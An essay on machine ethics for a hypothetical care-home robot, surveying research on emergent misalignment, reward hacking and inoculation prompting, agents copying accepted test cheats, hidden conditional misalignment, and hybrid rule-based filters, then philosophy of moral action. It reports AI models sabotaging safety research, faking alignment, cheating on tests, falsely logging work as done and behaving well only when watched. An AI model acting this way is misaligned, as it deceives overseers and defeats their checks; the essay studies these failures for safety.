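Training the model on plausible wrong answers caused slightly more misconduct than training it on absurd ones. Training on correct answers did not cause broad misconduct. Reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer, also caused broad misconduct. This is surprising because a score contains so little information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened some representation of bad conduct in general that the model already had.

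They looked for it by splitting the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and comparing them before and after training. One feature was most active on text from morally dubious or toxic characters. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it in a misaligned model reduced the misconduct. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used similar features in four openly available models and raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual explanation, that insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it shifts the model towards such characters.

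The effect seems to depend on rather artificial data. Vetter and colleagues traced their features to web stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written stories didn't reliably cause misconduct, but training on question-and-answer pairs they generated from the stories did.

#### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks could alone lead a model to broad misconduct. Anthropic's models sabotaged safety research and pretended to agree with their training. By contrast, Wang and colleagues had found more deception and sabotage of oversight after reward hacking on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment.

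Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at the available cheats in the instructions. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. They also tested the model in unrelated situations, including one where a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial regulations. Misalignment rose as cheating became more frequent, but did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

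Anthropic's most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat but no longer seems to learn that it is the sort of model that does wrong. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way scored about the same as models that had never cheated. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

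Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. After it had learned to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The views a model expresses may therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from later training.

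After training on insecure code caused misconduct, Wang and colleagues removed it with further training on about 200 harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the misconduct until certain contexts trigger it. A model could then pass the usual tests and still misbehave when something in its instructions resembled the original training.

### Copying a bad example

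A machine that learns how to behave from people can pick up their prejudices. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to hold conversations from people on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use Tay to argue that one can't derive what people ought to do from what they do. Choosing better examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because ordinary people have prejudices they don't notice, and studies have found similar biases in professional ethicists.

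Kim and colleagues are right that a learner which only imitates cannot reject a bad example. The care home may need only a few clear standards to exclude the worst examples, such as recordings of rough handling. The shortcuts that staff and machines accept from each other every day are harder to exclude.

Vaid studied such shortcuts in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents wrote code for problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

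The agents may have copied because they took acceptance as permission or because they learned from the record how to cheat. Vaid found some support for both explanations. When lone agents learned only that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when the record was empty and there was no such message. But cheats also spread after the system had rejected them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

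This was imitation within a task. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the agents hadn't acquired a lasting disposition as the retrained models had. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat still cheated more on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes (39% against 32%). Bad conduct can also spread by retraining, and then starting a new conversation doesn't remove it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned when trained on number sequences from a misaligned one, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

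Suppose several care-home robots share a delivery log, and one leaves a tray outside a locked door but logs the delivery as completed. Vaid's results suggest that the others might soon do the same. An early warning from an honest agent would help. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once a cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

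### Harms too rare to learn by trial

A robot that learns by trial has to cause a harm before it can learn to avoid it. The care home might accept that for a mild fright. But suppose one close pass in 10,000 makes somebody fall and break a hip, and the engineer sets the penalty for a fall at 20,000. A close pass otherwise earns an average of 0.5. The rare fall lowers the true average by 2, to −1.5, so the robot ought to wait, but it can't learn this until someone falls. There is a 61% chance that it will make 5,000 close passes without a fall, becoming more settled in the habit.

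The robot doesn't learn permanently from the first fall, either. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of pushing past drops to about −2,000, and the robot starts to wait. If it still tries pushing past now and then, each harmless try moves the value a tenth of the way back toward the reward for a harmless try. After 79 tries the value is above 0 again, and the robot goes back to pushing past everyone. A lower learning rate would preserve the memory for longer but would slow all the robot's other learning.

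Care robots can instead be tested in simulation, where a resident's fall injures no one. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) recommend extensive simulated testing for care robots that adapt to a particular home. They also warn that such testing is expensive and can't guarantee good conduct in situations nobody modelled.

Even when a situation has been modelled, the numbers may be wrong. If the simulator makes residents fall in one close pass out of 50,000 instead of 10,000, the penalty lowers the average by only 0.4. Pushing past is then worth +0.1, so the robot learns to do it even though the training itself worked properly. The true rate is also hard to discover, since estimating it depends on observing the accidents the home wants to prevent. For a grave harm that people can foresee, it seems wiser to build in the avoidance from the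 start, as Matarić did to keep her robots from damaging themselves.

### More behaviours than anyone can test

Hand-built behaviours don't require dangerous practice, but they can combine in ways their engineer didn't foresee, as CARMEL's pushes did in the narrow corridor. If each behaviour can be on or off, adding one doubles the number of combinations, so 4 behaviours have 16 combinations, 10 have 1,024 and 20 have more than a million. Testing every combination of 20 behaviours for one minute each would take about two years, and the results would also depend on the order in which the behaviours switched on.

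Suppose the care-home robot stops when someone faces it, to let them go first. It also calls a nurse if a person stands still in the corridor for a minute, and it leaves the corridor after calling, to keep the way clear. All three behaviours are sensible. A polite resident stops to let the robot pass, and it stops for her. A minute later it calls a nurse and drives away. The nurse arrives and finds nobody in trouble. After a dozen such calls, the staff may come more slowly when a resident has stopped because she feels faint.

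Brooks's method of testing each layer before adding the next catches some of these problems. Strict ranking also helps, because only one behaviour has control at a time. With twenty behaviours, the engineer has to check 20 cases and 380 possible switches from one behaviour to another, which is manageable. But these checks would miss the polite resident's case, which arises from a sequence of behaviours and her reaction to them. If the robot also learns, the engineer's results go out of date whenever a gain or a priority changes.

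### Can anyone guarantee a learned disposition?

These failures support the more general objection that nobody can guarantee anything about conduct a machine has learned. Even if the robot has learned the right act in 100 situations, countless rules agree on those 100 and disagree about the next one. If every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one, no learning method will do better on average than guessing in a new situation, a result known as the no free lunch theorem. Ramanayake and Nallur add that a bottom-up system contains no definition of ethical conduct, so there is nothing to check its behaviour against. They also point out that a network trained on care workers' behaviour may act inconsistently even in cases from its own training.

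Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues replied to this objection in 2018, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*. They agree that nobody can prove a machine will never do wrong, but they argue that a machine should only have to do as well as people do. We don't ask people for such proof before we let them join society, or ask them to explain how they acquired their morals.

They then show what a more modest proof could look like. If the engineers can restrict the robot to a limited set of candidate rules that includes the true one, machine learning theory gives the number of examples, m, that is enough:

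m ≥ (1 ÷ ε) × (ln|H| − ln δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the highest error rate the engineers will accept, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the robot's rule has 20 settings with 10 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ candidates. With a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, 4,905 examples are enough for an error rate of 1%, and about 490,000 are enough for an error rate of one in 10,000. A network with a billion such settings would need about 230 billion examples even for the 1% rate, although Shaw and colleagues note that far fewer may be enough in practice.

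The guarantee holds only if the examples have correct labels and come from the same range of situations the robot will meet. Labels from the supervisor's button don't meet the first condition. The formula also gives every mistake the same weight, so a robot with a 1% error rate could make all its mistakes with residents who use walking frames. Shaw and colleagues admit that finding a suitable set of rules and enough examples may be harder than programming the morals directly.

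Shaw and colleagues also propose that many agents learn from each other until they agree. In the simplest version, each agent keeps moving towards the average of the others. Three robots that stop 1, 1.5 and 2 metres from people would all end up at 1.5 metres. But robots that started at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres would converge on 0.4 just as reliably, so a stable agreement can still be wrong. Each agent could also give more weight to those it trusts, but it would use its own current principles to decide which to trust, so careless robots would trust other careless robots. Shaw and colleagues expect initial training on human data to keep the group within the range of human morals. The example of Vaid's teams of agents, which were also trained on human data, makes this less reassuring.

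The human standard is reasonable for everyday conduct, and the care home could test whether the robot meets it. If porters startle someone in one pass out of 200, about 600 passes in which the robot startles no one would show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. For a harm that porters cause once in 10,000 passes, the home would need about 30,000 passes without an accident. The same faulty software may also run in a thousand homes, while a careless porter works in only one. That seems a good reason to hold the robot to a higher standard than the porter where the harm is grave.

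Any such test assumes that the robot behaves the same way outside the test. The robot that learned to behave in front of the supervisor would pass easily. After a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. Judging the care-home robot from recordings of ordinary nights would help, provided that the robot could not tell from the cameras or the schedule when anyone would look at the recordings.

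## Adding explicit constraints to learned and reactive systems

A care home that can't fully test what its robot has learned might also give it some explicit principles, such as "don't pass close to anyone with a walking frame", creating a hybrid design. An engineer could write the principle into the reward, so that the robot loses points for every such pass while it learns. She could add a filter, a separate program that checks each proposed movement and blocks the forbidden ones. Or she could have the robot review its habits against the principle and change those that break it.

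### Principles in the reward

Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, put moral considerations into the rewards of agents that share electricity. In their simulated neighbourhood, each agent manages a household, an office or a school, and can draw on a local hydroelectric plant, store energy in a battery, give some away, or trade with the national grid. There usually isn't enough local energy for everyone.

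At each step, an agent receives 11 numbers, such as the hour and the charge in its battery, and chooses six amounts, such as how much to consume and how much to buy. An ordinary Q-table can't hold so many combinations, because choosing just two amounts between 0 and 1,000 watt-hours, in steps of one, gives more than a million possible actions.

The QSOM algorithm groups similar cases with self-organising maps. Each map is a grid of units, and each unit stands for a typical case. A new case pulls the nearest unit towards it, and that unit's neighbours a little, so the units gather where cases are common. QSOM has one map of 144 units for situations and another of 9 units for actions, so its Q-table has 1,296 entries. A second algorithm, QDSOM, uses a type of map that can rearrange itself after a sudden change.

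The reward formulas cover three goals: equal comfort across the neighbourhood, low over-consumption, and the agent's own comfort. One formula is a weighted sum of the last two, with a weight of 0.8 for low over-consumption and 0.2 for comfort. An agent that scores 0.9 for low over-consumption and 0.1 for comfort earns 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, a high reward even though its household is uncomfortable. Another formula multiplies the two scores, so the same agent earns only 0.09.

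In the hardest test, the goals changed during the run, as if society's morals had changed. For the first 2,000 steps, only over-consumption counted. The researchers then added equality, and after 6,000 steps they added comfort. These are the average scores over ten runs with a full year's pattern of demand, where a score close to 1 is very good:

| Algorithm | 26 buildings | 100 buildings |
|---|---|---|
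| QSOM | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| QDSOM | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| DDPG | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| MADDPG | 0.63 | 0.62 |

QSOM outperformed DDPG and MADDPG, two established methods that use deep neural networks. It also outperformed QDSOM, even though QDSOM's maps were designed for this kind of change. Chaput and colleagues tested the algorithms only on the energy task, so QSOM's lead may not hold on other tasks.

To stay adaptable, the agents never reduce their learning rates or random exploration, so a care-home robot of this type would keep trying the occasional close pass for as long as it worked there.

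The agent's choices remain bottom-up because they come entirely from its maps and its table. The principle shapes what the agent learns but can't block any of its actions.

#### Rules as judges

A reward formula is hard for a care-home manager to read or correct, so Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) used separate judging agents that apply written rules to do the scoring. The thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* describes two versions, each with separate judges for security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability.

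In the first version, LAJIMA, each judge labels the six parts of an action moral, immoral or neutral. Under one rule, for example, buying up to 100 watts from the national grid supports sustainability, and buying more goes against it. The judge's score is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels. A judge that labels one part moral and none immoral gives a score of 1, while one that labels one part moral and two immoral gives 1/3. The agent receives the average score, which is 2/3 with these two judges.

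Agents learned to satisfy the judges of affordability and supply almost perfectly when each judged alone, but reached only about 0.5 for inclusiveness. One likely reason is that rules with thresholds give a learner little guidance. If a care-home rule requires a robot to stay a metre away from people, passing someone at 90 centimetres earns no more than passing at 30, so the robot has no sign that it is improving until it happens to keep the full metre. A formula based on distance would reward every extra centimetre.

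The second version, which *AJAR* (2023) also presents, replaces the rules with arguments for and against an action, some of which defeat others. All its scores were above 0.9. This doesn't show that its agents behaved better than LAJIMA's, because the two versions score their agents differently. One of AJAR's scoring methods gives an action with no arguments on either side the full reward of 1, while another gives it 0.5.

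Arguments make it easier to repair a reward that agents have learned to exploit. The chapter describes an agent that hoards energy to earn praise for giving it away later. The designer adds the argument "hoarded energy in the previous step", which defeats the argument "gave energy" and stops the praise. Once somebody had noticed that the robot was drowning out cries with its chime, the engineer could correct its reward in the same way.

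Averaging the judges' scores settles every conflict between values in advance. Taking the lowest score stops an agent from neglecting one value, but it fails if a badly designed judge never gives more than 0.2, since the agent then gets no reward for improving anything else. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* summarises later work in which the agent keeps the scores separate and asks the user about dilemmas. If the care-home manager required at least 0.6 for punctuality and 0.8 for residents' comfort, and no available action reached both, the robot would ask her what to do and reuse her answer in similar situations. The summary calls the project a proof of concept, with values and rules that the designers chose.

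### A filter on proposed acts

Arkin designed his ethical governor for military robots in the late 2000s and named it after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. A behaviour-based control system, of the kind he had built from motor schemas, proposes actions. As the last step before action, the governor checks whether any proposed use of lethal force meets constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

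Some constraints are prohibitions and others are obligations. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it to, so the default is to hold fire. In one simulated mission, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks an attack because of the location. When the governor allows an attack, it compares weapons and firing positions to find an option that limits expected harm to civilians.

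In the care home, this arrangement would leave the robot standing still, because hardly any rule obliges it to roll down a corridor. The engineer would instead keep the prohibitions and let the robot do anything the rules don't forbid. That is reasonable for tea deliveries, but it brings back the problem that the list of rules may be incomplete.

Such a filter can also apply its rules only to what the robot detects. If nobody has marked the cemetery on the map, the governor will treat it as an ordinary field. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) class Arkin's work as simulation-based, so his simulations offer little evidence about how often real sensors would cause such errors.

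Arkin and Patrick Ulam added an ethical adaptor, which tightens the filter after something goes wrong. It keeps a number that the designers call guilt, which goes up if an attack does more harm than the governor had estimated. The robot loses the use of each class of weapon when guilt reaches the threshold for that class, and loses all its weapons when guilt reaches the maximum. Guilt can't fall during a mission, and only people can restore the robot's permissions afterwards.

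Each fright the care-home robot caused could add 10 points to its guilt score. At 20 points it would lose permission to overtake, and at 40 it could enter a corridor only when nobody was there. These restrictions would last until a nurse had looked into what happened. This corrects a weakness of learning by trial. The robot that made a resident fall went back to pushing past people after 79 harmless tries, but a guilt score would stay the same after that many harmless deliveries. However, the adaptor can only take options away. It can't teach the robot a gentler way to overtake, and it removes permissions as quickly for bad luck as for careless behaviour.

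### Simulating the consequences first

The governor needs a rule for each kind of forbidden act. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tried a more general filter, which predicts the consequences of each possible movement. Their robot, A, was a small wheeled machine with a few simple behaviours, including an avoidance reflex modelled on Braitenberg's vehicles. These behaviours could control the robot on their own, but a simulator called the "consequence engine" ran alongside them and could override the movement they selected.

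Every half-second, the engine had time to simulate about 30 possible movements, each for ten seconds ahead, and rate the danger to everyone from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a person who is walking towards a hole:

| Robot's next move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
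| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every move leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses the one that is safest for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the one that is least dangerous for the person. In the table, that move is ahead and right, because the bump stops the person short of the hole.

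The person's safety has absolute priority over the robot's. The robot would choose a move that lowered the danger to the person from 5 to 4 even if the move wrecked the robot. The rule also doesn't account for anyone waiting for what the robot is carrying. A robot bringing someone an inhaler would turn back to spare a passer-by a slight bump.

The experiments used an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a hole that existed only in software. When A was alone, heading for its goal took it straight towards the hole, and the engine steered it round every time. In the next trial, a second robot, H, played the part of the person and headed for the hole, which it couldn't detect. A rescued H in every run by leaving its route and getting in the way, which triggered H's own avoidance reflex and turned H aside. A then went on to its goal.

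The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, A saved neither robot 14 times, one robot 16 times and both 3 times, so it saved at least one about 58% of the time. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, gives one failure as an example of "really great dithering", in which A turned towards one robot, then the other, and reached neither.

The rule ranks any rescue above A's own safety, but it gives no way to choose between two equal rescues. A also made a new decision every half-second and had no record of the last one. It scored its movements by adding a pull towards its goal and a stronger pull towards any robot in danger, so two equal dangers could leave it stuck, like the robot in the corridor. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful runs to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, and A sometimes detected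 one danger slightly earlier.

Making A keep to its first choice for two seconds would probably save more robots, but it would also delay A's response if the other robot turned out to be in greater danger.

A's perfect record with one robot might not carry over to a care home. H swerved when A got in its way, but a woman with a walking frame may fall instead, so a slow collision with her should get a danger score above 4. A also relied on an external tracking system to locate the other robots and on a model of the arena that the researchers had programmed in advance, so it couldn't respond to changes such as a newly wet floor. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield gives a practical reason for choosing this kind of ethics, which is that a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue.

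### Revising quick responses by deliberation

A filter can repeatedly block the same bad proposal without making the robot any less likely to propose it again. In LIDA, a computer model of human thinking by Stan Franklin's team, deliberation can change the quick response itself. Wallach and colleagues proposed in 2010 how LIDA might make moral decisions. They had not built a moral agent of this kind, and they write that their account does not demonstrate that one will emerge.

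LIDA follows a theory by the psychologist Bernard Baars, in which many small processes compete for attention and the winner's information is sent to all the others. The model runs five to ten cycles a second and selects an action in each. Most of its moral choices would take only one cycle and would depend on feelings, which LIDA represents as positive or negative values that experience has linked to things and situations. This part is bottom-up and can fail as other bottom-up systems do. For example, Wallach and colleagues mention that negative feelings may become linked to outsiders and turn into prejudice.

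An unfamiliar situation triggers slower deliberation. Suppose the care-home robot is holding the tray of dressings when the resident cries out. One process generates a proposal to back away. Another generates the objection that she agreed to the treatment that morning, and a third generates a proposal to hold still. Each proposal starts a timer, and the robot acts on a proposal if its timer runs out before there is an objection. Explicit rules serve as reasons for or against a proposal. In Wallach and colleagues' own example, an employee thinks of copying expensive software from work, and the rule against stealing comes to mind as an objection.

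If the robot applies "stay during an agreed treatment" often enough, LIDA forms a new unit for that rule and links it to feelings. The rule then suppresses the proposal to back away within a single cycle. After each action, LIDA also compares the result with its prediction, and a mismatch changes how readily it acts that way again.

Wallach and colleagues foresaw something like A's dithering, since proposals and objections could alternate forever. In LIDA, each proposal or objection weakens every time it wins attention, and the timer gets shorter with every restart. Suppose the timer starts at 2 seconds and loses a fifth of its length each time, and the same objection returns after 1 second. The objection interrupts the first four attempts, when the timer is set to 2, 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02 seconds. On the fifth, the timer is set to only 0.82 seconds, so it runs out first and the robot acts with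 the objection unanswered. This avoids paralysis, but a robot under time pressure could override a good objection simply because the objection had already come up four times.

More seriously, deliberation usually begins only when a situation seems new. The robot that learned to squeeze past residents whenever the supervisor was out does so every day. Because the situation is familiar and the results match the robot's predictions, LIDA might never review the habit. Wallach and colleagues describe a further level that would reconsider the agent's own standards, but they hadn't implemented it.

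### Written rules for today's robots

Some current robots receive their rules in ordinary language. In January 2024, Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which language models suggested tasks for a fleet of robots and checked them against a "robot constitution" partly inspired by Asimov's laws. The constitution ruled out tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints got too high, and a human supervisor had an off switch.

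A care robot can't avoid every task that involves people, so it would need finer rules. In March 2025, Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise undesirable actions in scenes based on real images and hospital injury reports. They also had models generate constitutions from such scenes and amend the rules to allow for exceptions. With the best of these constitutions, a model agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with rules written by people or with no rules.

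In a companion study, the group took its test cases from science fiction. A generated constitution raised agreement with human values from 79.4% to 95.8%, and from 23.3% to 92.3% when the instructions tried to provoke bad behaviour. Written rules therefore seem to help most when someone tries to make the model misbehave, which may matter in a building full of visitors.

A second version of the benchmark, released in September 2025, added videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, to test whether a model would notice in time to intervene. In April 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model was better than the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash at recognising risks of injury, and that the gain was larger in video than in text.

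Arkin's governor applies its constraints by fixed logic, whereas a trained network interprets these constitutions. The network can probably interpret "don't touch residents" as allowing the robot to steady someone who is falling, without a list of exceptions. But people cannot tell from reading the rule how the network will apply it. At 84.3% agreement, it would disagree with people in about one case in six. The disagreement rate should be much lower for ordinary deliveries, because the benchmark concentrates on hazards. The tests also measure judgement more than movement, so a high score does not show that a robot can carry hot tea without spilling it.

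### Do hybrids combine the strengths or the faults?

In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) argue that most work on machine morality is either fully programmed or fully learned, and that more of it should lie in between. Rules are easy to regulate but miss preferences that people can't put into words. Learning picks up such preferences and adapts when they change, but it gives no guarantees. A hybrid could use learning in situations the rules don't cover and rules where learning is unsafe. Their "hybrid" category is broader than designs with a filter, because it also includes agents trained on moral rewards, such as their own Prisoner's Dilemma players.

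A hybrid might inherit the faults of both approaches, and the systems above give this objection some support. LAJIMA's agents had to learn by trial and error from rewards as coarse as the rules they came from. A's ethical rule left a tie, and its reactive control made it dither. Neither result counts against hybrids in general, because the designers could fix both faults without giving up the combination.

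Whether the faults add up or cancel out depends on how the parts affect each other. Suppose a well-trained robot proposes 20 dangerous passes in 1,000 encounters and a filter misses one in ten, so 2 get through. Now suppose the robot was trained with the filter in place. The filter blocked most of its dangerous passes, so the robot seldom frightened anyone and got little feedback that would teach it to stop proposing them. If it proposes 500 in 1,000 encounters, 50 get through, which is more than the 20 the well-trained robot would make with no filter.

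The engineer could penalise the robot for every proposal the filter blocks. The robot would then learn to propose fewer dangerous passes, but it might also learn which ones the filter misses, such as approaches from an angle where the camera can't see the walking frame. It would be safer to train the robot in simulation without the filter, with penalties for the simulated harm itself, and to add the filter when the robot starts work. She should also keep a log of what the filter blocks. If the number of blocked passes rises from 20 to 100 in a month, something has gone wrong with the robot's habits, even if no resident has noticed a difference.

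## Whether good conduct without moral reasons is moral

The care home can use a log of blocked passes to check whether its robot's habits are getting worse, but not to settle whether a robot with good habits is behaving morally. People who argue about whether it is are often arguing about different claims.

The weakest claim is that the robot's conduct is acceptable. It waits behind the woman with the walking frame, as anyone who knew the circumstances would want. A stronger claim is that the robot is sensitive to moral considerations, meaning that it waits because of something that makes waiting right, such as the risk of hurrying her, and would act differently without that risk. The strongest claim is that the robot is a moral agent, which deserves praise for waiting and would deserve blame for pushing past.

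Graff (2024) similarly distinguishes doing the right thing from being morally competent. A system that has always done the right thing may have done so only by luck, because its programming happened to match what morality required. A morally competent system must also be disposed to do the right thing in untested situations. Most supporters of machine ethics hope for this kind of competence and don't claim that machines can be full moral agents.

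### The rat and the trapped cagemate

Rats are a useful test case because nobody has given them moral rules. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) shut one rat in a small restrainer and let its cagemate roam around it. The free rat could open the restrainer by tipping its door over, but nobody had trained it to. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats were regularly opening the door within minutes. Only 5 of another 40 rats came to open the door regularly when the restrainer was empty or held a toy rat, in some cases with a free cagemate behind a screen.

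In another test, the free rat could open two restrainers, one holding its cagemate and one holding five chocolate chips. It opened both about equally quickly, and the cagemate got an average of 1.5 chips.

To test whether the free rat only wanted company, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the restrainer so that it released the trapped rat into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate but eventually stopped opening it when the restrainer was empty. The researchers concluded that empathy was the likely motive, though they acknowledged that a rat might be acting to end its own distress rather than its cagemate's.

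All nine rats, however, had first learned to open the door when opening it brought them company. In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, Silberberg, Allouch and Sandfort (2014) changed the order of the conditions. Rats that started with the separate arena didn't learn to free their cagemates, while experienced rats kept touching the door even when this freed nobody. Freed rats also often went back into the tube, so they may not have minded being in it much.

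The dispute has continued. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats on an anti-anxiety drug opened a restrainer to get chocolate but not to free a cagemate. If they had only wanted company, they should have freed the cagemate too. In another experiment, rats opened a door for a companion in a pool of water but not when the pool was dry. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues replied that rats like being near a pool, and that this and social contact together could explain a preference for freeing the wet rat. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found that rats which had learned to free a companion kept opening the box when it was empty, which looks more like a learned habit than a rescue.

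*Animal empathy reconsidered* (Newen, Griem and colleagues, 2026) rejects both the "romantic" view that rats have empathy just as adult humans do and the "killjoy" view that they only want company. It scores animals from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, with humans at 4 on all of them. Rats get 3.2 for flexible behaviour and 2.0 for registering another's emotional state, but only 0.4 for taking another's perspective. Some of the low scores reflect a lack of studies. Still, the review sensibly predicts that rats will help less appropriately when they would need to work out what the other animal knows or wants.

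The rat's conduct is acceptable. The rat also seems sensitive to something that matters morally, since it distinguishes a trapped companion from a toy and from a free companion. But hardly anyone would blame the seven rats that didn't become regular openers. In a separate test, the rats that became openers had been quicker to approach the edge of an open cage, so the others may just have been less bold.

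### Acting for a reason

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. His customers get what he owes them, but Kant thought his honesty had no moral worth. A similar thought leads to an argument against learned conduct:

1. An act is moral only if the agent does it for a moral reason.
2. An agent acts for a reason only if it takes something about the situation to count in favour of the act.
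3. A conditioned response comes from the strength of a link, and an agent that merely has the link takes nothing to count in favour of anything.
4. So a conditioned response is never a moral act, however much good it does.

If the rat opens the door for company, it resembles the shopkeeper. If it opens the door to end its own distress, it's a little closer to a moral agent, because its cagemate's trouble causes that distress. But the rat still isn't acting for the cagemate's sake.

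Yet much of what good people do is no more deliberate than this. A nurse who catches a falling patient doesn't first consider why she should. Around 1990, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that ethical skill develops like skill at driving or chess, in that beginners follow rules while experts see what the situation calls for and do it. The biologist Francisco Varela's book *Ethical Know-How* similarly treats most ethical conduct as an immediate response to a situation rather than a result of reasoning. Varela drew on the Chinese philosopher Mencius, who thought that anyone would feel alarm on seeing a child about to fall into a well, and that people become good by extending such responses to less obvious cases.

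Aristotle, the Dreyfus brothers and Varela did not think that just any habit was enough. Aristotle, whose account of habit Gips connected with learning machines, still required a just person to know what she is doing, to choose it for its own sake and to act from a settled character. The Dreyfus brothers thought that learners had to care about their successes and failures to become experts. Varela expected an expert to be able to reconstruct afterwards what justified the act. The appeal to skill therefore shows that an agent can act for a reason without first thinking of it, but not that a link between "frame" and "wait" amounts to having a reason.

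Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a better idea of what a learned response would need. He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a robust, reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. On his account, infants acquire it much as they learn about objects and language, by predicting what will happen and correcting their mistakes, and in doing so they build models of what other people want, believe and intend. A quick moral judgement may then draw on a great deal of knowledge, even if the person can't explain it.

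Railton cites votes by his own students on variants of the trolley problem, though he calls this evidence only suggestive. About 75% say that one should not push the large man off the footbridge. In a variant called Beckon, you can save the five workers only by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and die, and 60 to 70% say that one should not do it. Crockett explains the footbridge case by the bad results that pushing people has had in the past, but this doesn't easily explain the Beckon votes, because beckoning is normally harmless. In a variant called Wave, however, you wave the five workers off the track and a bystander misreads the gesture and steps onto it, and 70 to 90% would wave.

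Railton asked people how far they would trust a roommate who had pushed, beckoned or waved. Most said they would trust the roommate less for pushing or beckoning, while waving made little difference. Railton infers that people quickly imagine what kind of person would do such a thing. If he is right, their intuitions respond to intentions and character, not just to bodily force.

A robot could have some of this sensitivity without being able to state a reason, and engineers could test for it. Suppose a porter is pushing a trolley with a folded walking frame on top. A robot that has linked "frame" to "wait" will follow the porter down the corridor, while one that waits because people who lean on frames can't easily step aside will overtake him. The rats in the 2011 study passed a slow version of this test when they stopped opening the empty restrainer, but those in the later study that kept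 opening an empty box did less well.

Acting from habit has the advantage that a robot that looks up a stored value always gets an answer. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, objects that a machine that reasons about moral questions isn't guaranteed to reach one.

The argument about reasons is only partly relevant to safety. Kant's shopkeeper is honest only while honesty is profitable, and the robot that kept its distance only in front of the supervisor had the same weakness. Engineers therefore need to know what a robot's response depends on. Whether the robot also waits for the resident's sake, in Kant's sense, affects only how much credit it deserves.

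### From what people do to what they ought to do

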